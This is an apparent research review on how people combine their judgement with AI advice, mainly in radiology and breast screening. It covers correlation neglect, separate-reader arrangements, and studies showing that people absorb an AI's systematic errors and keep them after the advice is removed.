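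Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested what radiologists do with this extra knowledge when they also get AI advice. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and used X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The radiologists read some cases with the X-ray alone and others with the AI's probabilities, the patient's history or both. For two broad groups of findings, one in the lungs and one around the heart, they estimated how likely the finding was and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

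### What the advice and the history each added

The AI agreed with the five experts more closely than 78% of the participants did. The researchers measured agreement with the AUC, the chance that a patient who has the finding gets a higher score than one who does not. The AI's AUC was 0.85. Statistically combining the AI's scores with the radiologists' own judgements raised it to 0.88, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked.

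Yet the AI's advice did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the patient's history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the experts' answer. Some of this small gain may have come from the answer key, because the five experts who wrote it had seen the same histories.

The average effect was small because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI gave an intermediate probability, and when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent. Someone who uses information correctly should never do worse on average for having more of it, since she can always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have been combining the AI's advice with their own judgment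 badly.

### Counting one shadow twice

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds of disease by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. The AI then reports 80% too, because it has detected the same shadow. Its report adds no new information, so the right answer is still 80%. If she treats the report as separate evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, and arrives at 94%.

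Agarwal and colleagues looked for this mistake by fitting a formula to the cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without advice. It works with the logarithm of the odds, so that pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying:

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from her own reading)

An ideal reader would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to her. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, overlooking what the two had in common.

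In the shadow example, the mistakes nearly cancel, and a reader with these weights ends up at about 83%, close to the correct 80%. If the AI had instead reacted to a different, equally strong sign that she had overlooked, the correct answer would be 94%, but she would still say 83%. Because she gives the same answer whether the AI repeats her evidence or adds to it, she loses much of what the AI could add.

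Underweighting explains why good advice was wasted, but not why advice did harm. Correlation neglect can explain the harm because it sometimes moves a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 70% because of a shadow, and the AI's estimate is 30%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she becomes more confident, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But the AI's estimate takes account of the same shadow and is much lower than hers, so she should probably become less confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correlation neglect pointed the wrong way in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, advice moved the radiologists about four percentage points further from the experts' answer, whereas ideal use of it would have moved them more than eight points closer.

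These weights describe the group, but individual radiologists varied, and about 48% of them improved with the AI's help. The experiment doesn't establish why the others didn't improve. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI could do.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not to a radiologist advised by the AI. They calculated the best way to divide the lung cases if a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. If missing a finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything alone. Even if a miss costs far more, radiologists should read only about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's advice. This division may be efficient, but it removes the redundancy because most cases then have only one reader. The AI's probability also determines who reads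 each case, so a radiologist may never see a case on which the AI is confidently wrong.

### How overlap and trust interact

Teaching people to trust an AI more might not help, since underweighting it can partly offset correlation neglect. Bennouna and colleagues model this with one number for how much of the AI's evidence a person already has and another for how much weight she gives the AI. In data from ChatBench, where 643 people answered multiple-choice questions, a chatbot's help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only 28.5% of the weight that an ideal reasoner would.

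The table applies the model's formula to a person who is right 75% of the time on her own and neglects the overlap completely.

| AI's accuracy alone | Share of the AI's evidence she already has | Her accuracy if she gives the AI full weight | Her accuracy if she gives it 0.285 of that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 85% | 81% |
| 80% | 60% | 79% | 78% |
| 65% | 90% | 74% | 75% |

When the AI brings mostly new evidence, distrusting it loses her more than three points. She does better to distrust a weak AI that mostly repeats what she knows, because she then has less to count twice. In the middle row, she can't beat the AI with either weight. In a simulation in ChatBench, raising trust in the AI to the right level added about 2.6 points for people using GPT-4o and almost nothing for people using the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

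*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, from the same group of researchers, predicts how the value of AI advice will change as AI improves. It assumes that the useful information about a type of case is a fixed pool, and that an improving AI picks up more of it at random. If a doctor has 40% of the pool, then about 40% of the AI's information will overlap with hers, however much it picks up. At low overlap, AI advice helps until the AI does better alone. At medium overlap, advice from a weak AI does harm, but advice from a stronger one helps. At high overlap, the doctor never gains from seeing the advice. In all three situations, the AI eventually does better alone unless people learn to use it better.

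The model gives some reason to doubt that the overlap will stay constant. Neither an AI that learns from doctors' notes nor a doctor who learns from the AI picks up evidence at random. Bennouna and colleagues also allow that two AI systems with different training can overlap with the same person to different degrees, and they suggest training AI to supply what people lack.

These models deal with overlap in evidence, while Byun and Wilder, whose work on uncertain AI quality appeared in the first section, look at overlap in errors. Their proof shows how a person could be sure of gaining from an AI that she does not fully understand. She first compares its forecasts with her own on many questions, which is easy because she doesn't need to know the outcomes. She then removes the part of each AI forecast that she could have predicted from her own, and adjusts her forecast by a small fraction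 of what remains. As long as the AI is at least slightly informative and the errors are not positively correlated, a small enough adjustment is guaranteed to reduce her average error.

With positively correlated errors, the remainder may point the wrong way. The guarantee then holds only if:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest she considers possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth. If 40% of the variation in her forecasts is noise, γ can be up to 0.4 times δ, but if only 10% is noise, the limit falls to 0.1 times δ. Less shared error is therefore enough to remove the guarantee when the expert is better. The limit exists because she is uncertain how her forecasts, the AI's forecasts and the outcomes are related. If she knew exactly, she could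 benefit from any new information the AI had.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

A hospital could try to avoid these errors of judgement by using a formula to combine the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the two parties, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This holds even if both parties are calibrated, meaning, for instance, that 80% of the patients to whom they give an 80% chance of disease turn out to have it.

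For example, a radiologist and an AI might assess the same 100 scans, each giving a probability of 80% to fifty scans and 40% to the other fifty.

| Radiologist | AI | Scans | Diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. Of the fifty scans to which she gives an 80% chance of disease, forty are diseased, and of the fifty to which she gives 40%, twenty are. The AI's figures are the same. Alone, each is right on 70 of the 100 scans. On the twenty disputed scans, one gives 80% and the other 40%. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60%, so that rule calls these scans diseased, as does a rule that follows whoever is more confident. Both rules are wrong on all twenty and right on only 60 of the 100 scans.

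Someone with records of how past disagreements turned out would know that disputed scans are healthy here, and would get 80 right. Calibration measures how reliable each party is on its own, but not when the other disagrees. This is why the methods in earlier sections that successfully combined people with image classifiers, and physicians with language models, were first trained on cases with known answers.

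Peng and colleagues identify one exception. When a calibrated forecaster is completely certain, it is safe to follow that forecaster whatever the other predicts. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious mistakes, much as automated systems do with line calls in tennis. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the 5% of errors may all fall on the cases where the two disagree. The theorem shows what can happen but not how often, so a simple rule may still work well in practice.

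### Keeping the judgements apart

The results for the radiologists and for the physicians in the skin-disease study fit the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI teams on average did no better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. More recent research has tried to explain these failures and has tested arrangements in which people don't have to weigh the AI's advice.

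*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied one such arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. It compared this method with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which covered subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. The data contained more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements by 1,229 people. The second-person method was more accurate on every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

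On average, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in about 13%. When people received advice that contradicted their first answer, they switched to it in only 34% of the cases where the advice was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong. A second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The table gives the approximate number of correct decisions per 100 cases, calculated from these averages.

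| Who settles the disagreement | AI right, first person wrong (21 cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| A second person without advice | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The second person improves on advice mainly by accepting more of the AI's correct answers. On these rough averages, the total is no better than always following the AI, although results differ between datasets. The second person is also a worse check on the AI than an advised first person, catching six of its errors instead of ten. Berger and colleagues report the same weakness directly. When the AI was wrong, their method was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people without it. They attribute this to people and the AI making similar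 choices on those cases. If the AI's errors do much more harm than the person's, as they may when the person is a backup, the method with the best overall accuracy can be the wrong choice.

The figures for advised people are also some evidence for having people judge cases before they see the AI's advice. People who have already chosen an answer usually keep it when the advice is wrong, although they also reject most of the good advice. In the previous section's study, by contrast, raters had help from the start, and many of their potential corrections disappeared. Judging first therefore seems to protect the corrections people can make, but not to teach them when to accept the AI's advice.

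The method's advantage over AI advice depends on the second person's accuracy. Berger and colleagues divided the people in five of the datasets into three groups by their accuracy without AI. When the second person came from the most accurate group, the method beat AI advice by 17 points for the weakest first readers and nearly six for the strongest, but when the second person came from the least accurate group, it did one to three points worse. The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so a hospital would want to save its best specialists for this role.

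Explaining the AI's advice did little to change the comparison. The second-person method beat explained advice in 11 of 16 conditions and clearly lost in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone were right only 51% of the time, so close to chance that a second opinion was of little use.

Berger and colleagues assembled these decisions afterwards from answers people had given alone. In a real clinic, a second doctor would probably know about the disagreement and might find out which answer came from the AI.

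### AI as a separate reader in breast screening

Breast screening is a good place to test separate reading because programmes in several European countries already use it. Two radiologists examine each mammogram, and a consensus meeting discusses any that either finds suspicious. An AI can join as a third reader whose results the first two don't see.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women screened in Germany. Two of ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the results of Transpara, a commercial AI program. A consensus meeting then discussed every case that a radiologist or the AI had flagged, with the AI's results available. Doctors found 115 breast cancers.

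| | AI flagged it | AI did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist flagged it | 92 | 13 |
| Neither radiologist flagged it | 10 | unknown |

The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists found thirteen that the AI had missed. These counts do not show which was the better backup. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. The thirteen that only the radiologists found included four triple-negative cancers, which are more aggressive. These numbers are small, however. Of all twelve triple-negative cancers, the AI found eight and a single radiologist found about ten on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the AI also sent 861 more cases to the consensus meeting and led to 149 more women being called back for tests, about 15 women for each extra cancer found.

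The number that matters most for shared failures is unknown, because the study did not count cancers that all three readers missed. Those cancers are found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Lehnen and colleagues mention that double reading in the German programme caught about 70% of cancers in earlier years. If that held here, the 105 cancers the radiologists flagged would be part of a total of about 150, and more than 30 would have been missed by both the radiologists and the AI. Some of those would not yet have been visible on the mammogram, so no reader could have found them.

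*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), a Danish study, did include the cancers that appeared later. It applied an AI to 249,402 past screenings and followed the women for two years. When set to be as sensitive as the first radiologist, the AI flagged 1,292 of the 2,033 cancers and the radiologists flagged 1,291, but the two sets of cancers differed. Of the cancers that screening had caught, the AI flagged 1,166 and the first radiologists 1,252. Of the roughly 557 that appeared between screenings, the AI flagged 126 and the first radiologists 39. The comparison on cancers caught by screening favours the radiologists, because a cancer counts as caught only if radiologists acted on it at the time.

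Even if the 126 and the 39 had no cancers in common, both readers missed at least 392 of the later cancers, so the φ between the AI's misses and the first radiologist's was at least about 0.26. The two readers' errors differed enough for each to help the other, but they were far from independent. Some of the correlation comes from later cancers that were invisible at screening.

The AI may be more useful as a replacement for the second radiologist than as a third reader. In the German study, one average radiologist and the AI would have flagged 111 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, although the difference was not statistically significant. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, which screened more than 50,000 women, one radiologist with the AI found 261 cancers, while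 two radiologists found 250. These results fit the image experiments, where adding a machine to a person often helped more than adding a second person.

Even when the AI and the radiologists read separately, a consensus meeting still has to weigh the AI's opinion when deciding which women to recall. According to DOTmed, the meetings in ScreenTrustCAD recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only a radiologist had flagged. Yet Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that cancer was more common among recalled women if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The meetings seem to have given the AI too little weight, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did. But this isn't certain, because a meeting that recalls only the most convincing AI cases will find cancer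 in a larger share of them. To settle it, researchers would need to know how many women developed cancer after the AI flagged them and the meeting decided not to recall them.

An arrangement other than separate reading has also worked in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists read mammograms with the AI's support. The AI also sorted the mammograms, sending those with a high risk score to two radiologists and the rest to one. HealthDay's *ai assisted mammograms catch more hard to detect breast cancers* (2026) reports that this increased detection by 29% and that 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings. An earlier analysis found that it had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Because the trial tested sorting and support together, its success does not show that radiologists weighed the advice well.

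*BiotechHunter's A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* describes a much larger trial, of 400,000 women, that began in October 2025. Here too, radiologists in the AI group see the AI's opinion first, in a one-page report that appears before any of the images when they open an examination. The comparison group has no AI, so the trial can show whether this assistance helps, but not whether radiologists would do better if they read the images before the report.

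## Medical students advised by a biased AI: errors that outlast the advice

The raters and radiologists in the last two sections judged cases either while seeing an AI's advice or before seeing it. Many human backups will instead have worked with an AI for months before having to judge without it, because it has broken down or because somebody wants an independent opinion. If they keep making the AI's mistakes, which is called bias transmission, then removing its advice does not restore their independence.

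Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested this on 86 medical students with an average age of about 20. The students looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether each patient had Lindsay syndrome, a disease invented for the study so that nobody would have prior knowledge of it. Each picture contained 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. A sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative, but the rule was reversed for some students, chosen at random. Everyone practised on 12 samples before starting.

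Half of the students then classified 60 samples with an AI's label, "positive" or "negative", displayed above each picture. The other half did the same task without labels. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers had fixed its answers in advance. It was right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. Those ten all came after the first ten samples, so the students had no early reason to distrust the AI. The researchers did not tell the students how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right. Finally, both groups classified 25 new samples without the AI. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer.

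| | Students who had the AI | Students who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 40/60 samples, during the advice | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on the 40/60 samples, after the advice | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on other samples, during the advice | 0% | 1% |
| Errors on other samples, after the advice | 0% | 2% |
| Equal samples given the AI's wrong label for 40/60 samples | 76% | 39% |

The 35% is automation bias, because the wrong label was on the screen. About three-quarters of the effect remained after the labels were gone. The students also extended the mistake to the equal samples, a type the AI had never labelled.

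On the other samples, the students who had worked with the AI did slightly better than the control group, even after the AI's advice stopped. This benefit is less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Each student made dozens of judgements, and differences of one or two percentage points between two groups of 43 can be significant only if the test treats all those judgements as independent. The difference between 26% and 1% is too large for this to matter much.

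### What the error rates mean for a backup

Vicente and colleagues do not report φ, the correlation between two channels' errors, but a rough value follows from their rounded rates. Suppose samples arrive in the same mix as in the first part of the experiment, so that one in six is of the type the AI gets wrong. The AI is then wrong on 16.7% of all samples. A student who used to have its advice is wrong on 26% of that sixth and on almost nothing else, which is 4.3% of all samples. Both are wrong on the same 4.3%. Dividing the excess joint error by the two standard deviations gives:

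φ = (0.043 − 0.167 × 0.043)/(0.373 × 0.204) ≈ 0.48

A student who never had the AI is wrong on 1% of the samples the AI gets wrong and on 2% of the rest, or 1.8% overall. The student and the AI are both wrong on about 0.2% of samples, slightly less than the 0.3% expected by chance, so φ is about zero. Rounding makes little difference. If the advised students' error rate on samples the AI gets right were 0.4% rather than zero, their φ would be 0.45.

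A φ of 0.48 is the highest possible with these two error rates, because practically every mistake the student makes is one the AI also makes. Of 1,000 AI mistakes, a student who never worked with the AI would fail to catch about 10, while a student who had worked with it would fail to catch about 260.

An ordinary accuracy test would show a much smaller difference. With this mix of samples, the advised students would score about 96% and the control students about 98%. The advised students could even score higher if the AI got fewer samples wrong. Suppose only 20 samples in 1,000 are of the type it gets wrong. At the same error rates, the control students would make about 20 mistakes, nearly all on samples the AI gets right, and the advised students would make about 5, nearly all on samples it gets wrong. An examiner would prefer the advised students, although they would miss a quarter of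 the AI's errors and the control students would miss hardly any. This example assumes that students learn a rare error as readily as a common one, which the experiment did not test.

### The first experiments

The idea came from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), which used the same task with people who were not medical students. The first experiment covered only the period when the AI was advising. In the second, conducted online with 199 people, participants with the AI misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6% for those without it. After the advice stopped, the rates were 18% and 5%.

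In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI. Those who had the AI first were wrong on 37% of the 40/60 samples with its advice and on 33% afterwards, which was not a statistically significant drop. Those who worked alone first were wrong on 7%, then on 37% once the advice began. Vicente and Matute had expected that practice without the AI might protect people from its mistakes, but it did not. Noticing the mistakes was not enough either, since about 81% of the participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations.

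People may have kept making errors because they needed time to start examining the samples again after reading labels, or because they had learned a new idea of what a positive sample looks like. If they were only slow to readjust, their errors should have declined as they worked through the unaided samples, but in the third experiment the errors did not decline significantly. Results on the equal samples in that experiment also support the learning explanation. People who had already worked with the AI gave those samples the label the AI favored 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had not yet worked with it. But in the second experiment, errors on the 40/60 samples fell by about half when the advice stopped, so some of the effect probably depends on seeing the label.

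People differed in how much they followed the AI. In the second experiment, individual error rates on the 40/60 samples had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points while the advice was on screen. If everyone had been equally likely to follow a wrong label, the standard deviation would have been about 15. Some people must have copied the AI nearly every time and others hardly ever. They varied less after the advice stopped, but still far more than chance would explain. An organisation that employed people like these would have some good backups and some nearly useless ones, and an average φ would not show which were which.

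Asking people what they think of the AI might help to identify those who make its errors. Among the medical students, those who found the AI more helpful made more of its errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 during the advice and 0.63 afterwards. It is unclear which causes which, because someone who always agrees with an AI will naturally think it accurate. In the third experiment of 2023, which gave everyone the AI at some point, these correlations were close to zero.

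### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Earlier sections gave some support for having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows a limit to this protection. Participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

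An initial group of 50 people called 53% of the sets sad. The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, and guessing "sad" more often was an easy way to predict them. When the researchers trained it on correct labels instead, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased.

Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more. Each time they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change theirs. Their initial answers drifted towards the network's bias, from 50.7% sad in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they had picked up its bias from earlier sets.

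Seeing the AI's answer can therefore make a person's opinions on later cases less independent of the AI, even if she commits to her own answer first. A hospital that wants a reader's judgment to stay independent may have to keep the AI's answers from her altogether, or at least show her the correct diagnosis along with them.

The drift did not occur when participants saw answers they knew came from other people. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot switched the labels. In the last block, the share of "sad" answers reached 55.3% when the network's answers were presented as a person's, and 54.6% when human answers were presented as an AI's. Both the network's more biased answers and people's beliefs about AI seem to have contributed to the drift.

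In a second task, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by 25 percentage points on average. After people had worked with it for five blocks of trials, their own estimates were about five points too high, and the error had grown over time. In the main version of this task, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so working with an algorithm can also improve people's judgement when the algorithm is right. Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its experts have absorbed an AI's bias just by asking them.

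A real product had a similar effect without giving any advice. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, drew white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After people looked at some of these pictures, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. The question has no definite right answer, so this is weaker evidence of shared error than the other tasks provide.

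### Do warnings help?

If people follow an AI because they think it is reliable, telling them that it makes mistakes might keep them from adopting its errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this in three experiments with the tissue samples. In the first, 175 students each read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%. The other two experiments ran online with 198 and 243 people, some of whom read a general warning that AI systems are fallible, can be biased and can give wrong recommendations. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

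The table gives errors on the type of sample the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors during the advice | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
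| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

After the advice ended, people who had read a warning about errors made fewer of the AI's mistakes than unwarned people in all three experiments, by 12, 14 and 9 points, but the groups did not differ significantly in the first. In the third, Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the carryover of the AI's mistakes because unwarned people differed significantly from people who never had the AI, while warned people did not. That argument is weak, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Still, three differences in the same direction, one of them fairly well supported, make it likely that warnings help somewhat.

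For the third experiment, the calculation used for the medical students gives a φ of about 0.3 for unwarned people, 0.15 for warned people and zero for people who never had the AI. On these rough figures, a warning that takes a few seconds to read cut the correlation by about half.

Oddly, the warning in the third experiment had almost no effect while the advice was on screen but a larger effect afterwards. Perhaps warned people still copied the labels but believed them less, so they gave them up more easily.

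Warnings had no detectable effect on how people classified the equal samples in any of the three experiments. In the second, warned people gave those samples the AI's preferred label 59% of the time, compared with 66% for unwarned people, a difference that could easily be chance. A warning may therefore help least when the evidence is finely balanced, which is often when a second opinion is most useful.

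People also can't learn from a general warning which recommendations to doubt. In the first experiment, those who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, which was roughly right and closer to the truth than either other group's estimate. Yet they followed its wrong advice most often, and apparently did not know when it was wrong.

Warnings can also make people too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people trust a fair model less. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, warned people did no worse on the samples the AI got right, but those samples were easy to judge without help. On a harder task, someone who ignored a mostly accurate AI could make many more mistakes.

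### How far the results apply to real experts

In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, two doctors doubted that the 2023 experiments had much bearing on medicine. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, pointed out that the participants were not trained professionals and the AI was not an approved medical product. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology agreed and said that the premise did not match medical imaging. Kvedar still thought the design was almost flawless as a psychology study.

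The 2025 study answers this criticism only in part. Its participants were medical students, but comparing the numbers of pink and yellow cells requires no medical knowledge. The study shows that the students were no more cautious than other people when a task looked like their future profession. A pathologist with twenty years of experience has a firm idea of what a diseased sample looks like, which may be harder to shift. Vicente and Matute cite research by Adam and colleagues in which biased advice about mental health emergencies swayed experts too, but this was automation bias, since the experts still had the advice in front of them.

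The task was also very easy. Vicente and colleagues argue that if a flawed AI can mislead people who could see the right answer, it should mislead them even more when the evidence is complicated. This is plausible, but an easy, repetitive task with nothing at stake may also encourage people to stop looking. In the online experiments of 2026, participants earned about £1.30 regardless of how well they did. Glickman and Sharot paid bonuses for good performance on the face and dot tasks and still found that people adopted the AI's bias, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

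The lack of feedback is a more serious limitation. After the practice round, the students had only the AI's labels to show them where to draw the line between positive and negative. Learning from those labels was not unreasonable, and Glickman and Sharot make the same point about people who believe an AI is better than they are. A doctor who regularly sees biopsy results could discover that the AI was wrong about a certain kind of tissue. But a radiologist who reads scans remotely may never hear what happened to the patients, and people who rate AI outputs often have no answer key. The experiments are most relevant to work like this, where feedback is scarce.

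The experiments also do not show how long the effect lasts. The unaided samples came directly after the advised ones, and the whole session took about 15 minutes in the online experiments of 2026. The 2023 paper's claim that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term" goes well beyond its evidence. Vicente and colleagues recommend testing people again after a gap. But the students had seen only ten wrong labels, whereas a doctor who uses a flawed system every day might see thousands. In practice, the effect could therefore fade within hours, or it could be stronger and last longer than anything measured in these experiments.

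The fictitious AI was unusual too, because it was always wrong about one easily recognised type of sample and never wrong about anything else. This is probably the easiest kind of error for a person to learn, which helps explain why φ reached its maximum. Real systems do make some consistent errors, as when Sonnet gave the same wrong answer about unsafe robot tasks five times in a row, but many of their errors are more scattered, and a person can hardly turn those into a rule. Someone who learns from a system with more ordinary faults may therefore gain from its accuracy and pick up fewer of its mistakes.

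## Doctors who trained or worked with AI: accuracy and shared errors without it

In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used a real AI, whereas the one that advised the medical students in the last section was fictitious and its mistakes followed one simple rule. At a large teaching hospital in China, 576 medical trainees with no experience of radiology learned to tell cancerous lung nodules from harmless ones on CT scans. The company LinkDoc had trained the AI on more than 40,000 patient cases.

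All the trainees attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases, then classified 30 new scans, half of which showed cancers. Surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change had confirmed that the other nodules were harmless. When the AI helped, it outlined the nodule, gave a probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume and location. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. Trainees who had the AI knew it could be wrong. The best 3% of performers won a small cash prize.

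### Training with AI and then working without it

In the first experiment, 336 trainees formed four groups of 84. One group had the AI only during the workshop, one only while classifying the 30 scans, one during both and one during neither.

| When trainees had the AI | Individual accuracy | Common-error score | Accuracy of committees of three | Accuracy if errors were independent | Dependence penalty |
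|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 47.1 | 70.5% | 75.6% | 0.051 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 73.3% | 79.7% | 0.064 |
| The 30 scans only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 82.6% | 84.9% | 0.023 |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 88.8% | 90.8% | 0.020 |

Training with the AI raised the trainees' unaided accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, or about one more scan read correctly in every 30. The gain is modest, but it shows that they learned something they could use without the AI.

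The other measures concern errors that trainees shared with each other, not with the AI. For the common-error score, He and colleagues took each scan a trainee got wrong, counted how many others in the group also got it wrong, and averaged the counts. If a trainee misread two scans, and 20 others misread the first and 40 misread the second, the trainee would score 30. The score falls whenever a group makes fewer mistakes, even if the remaining mistakes are just as strongly correlated.

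The dependence penalty, which adjusts for the number of mistakes, is the gap between the accuracy of committees and the accuracy they would have reached if their members' errors had been independent. To calculate it, He and colleagues formed every possible committee of three from each group and took the majority's answer on each scan. The penalty was 6.4 points after training with the AI, instead of 5.1, and He and colleagues conclude that such training makes people's errors more alike.

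The published scores give only weak support for this. In the group that never had the AI, trainees misread 32% of scans overall, but when one trainee made a mistake, an average of 47.1 of the other 83 trainees (57%) made the same one. These figures imply a correlation (φ) of about 0.36 between two trainees' errors. The same calculation gives about 0.29 after training with the AI, so by this measure the errors became slightly less correlated.

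The penalty can rise while φ falls because it also depends on how mistakes are spread across the scans. If 80% of a group misreads a scan, a committee of three will misread it 90% of the time, so voting adds ten percentage points of error. If 95% misread it, voting adds only four. Training may have turned some scans that almost everyone misread into scans that most people misread, which would help individuals more than committees. The increase in the penalty was also small. It was statistically significant, but the test compared 5,000 random sets of committees drawn from the same trainees and scans. Because a computer can draw any number of such sets, the test doesn't show that the result would hold for other trainees or scans.

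Missed cancers are a more serious concern if these trainees are to serve as backups. Committees trained with the AI missed 23.0% of the cancers, compared with 17.5% for committees that never had it. The AI-trained committees were more accurate overall because they gave false alarms on 30.3% of the harmless nodules instead of 41.5%. Individuals trained with the AI also missed more cancers, 25.3% instead of 21.2%, but chance could explain that difference.

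### Practising with the AI

In the first experiment, trainees who had the AI's help while classifying the scans shared fewer errors than the others. To see how trainees did once they no longer had that help, he and colleagues ran a second experiment with 240 new trainees in three groups of 80, who all classified the last 15 scans without the AI. One group had its full help on the first 15 scans. Another had it only in the workshop, where it showed the outline of the nodule and the probability of cancer but not most of the other features.

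| When trainees had the AI | Unaided accuracy on the last 15 scans | Common-error score | Committee accuracy | Dependence penalty | Cancers that committees missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 77.8% | 31.9 | 82.1% | 0.052 | 19.1% |
| The first 15 scans | 87.7% | 18.4 | 93.2% | 0.026 | 6.9% |
| Training only, with less detail | 82.4% | 29.4 | 86.1% | 0.058 | 13.3% |

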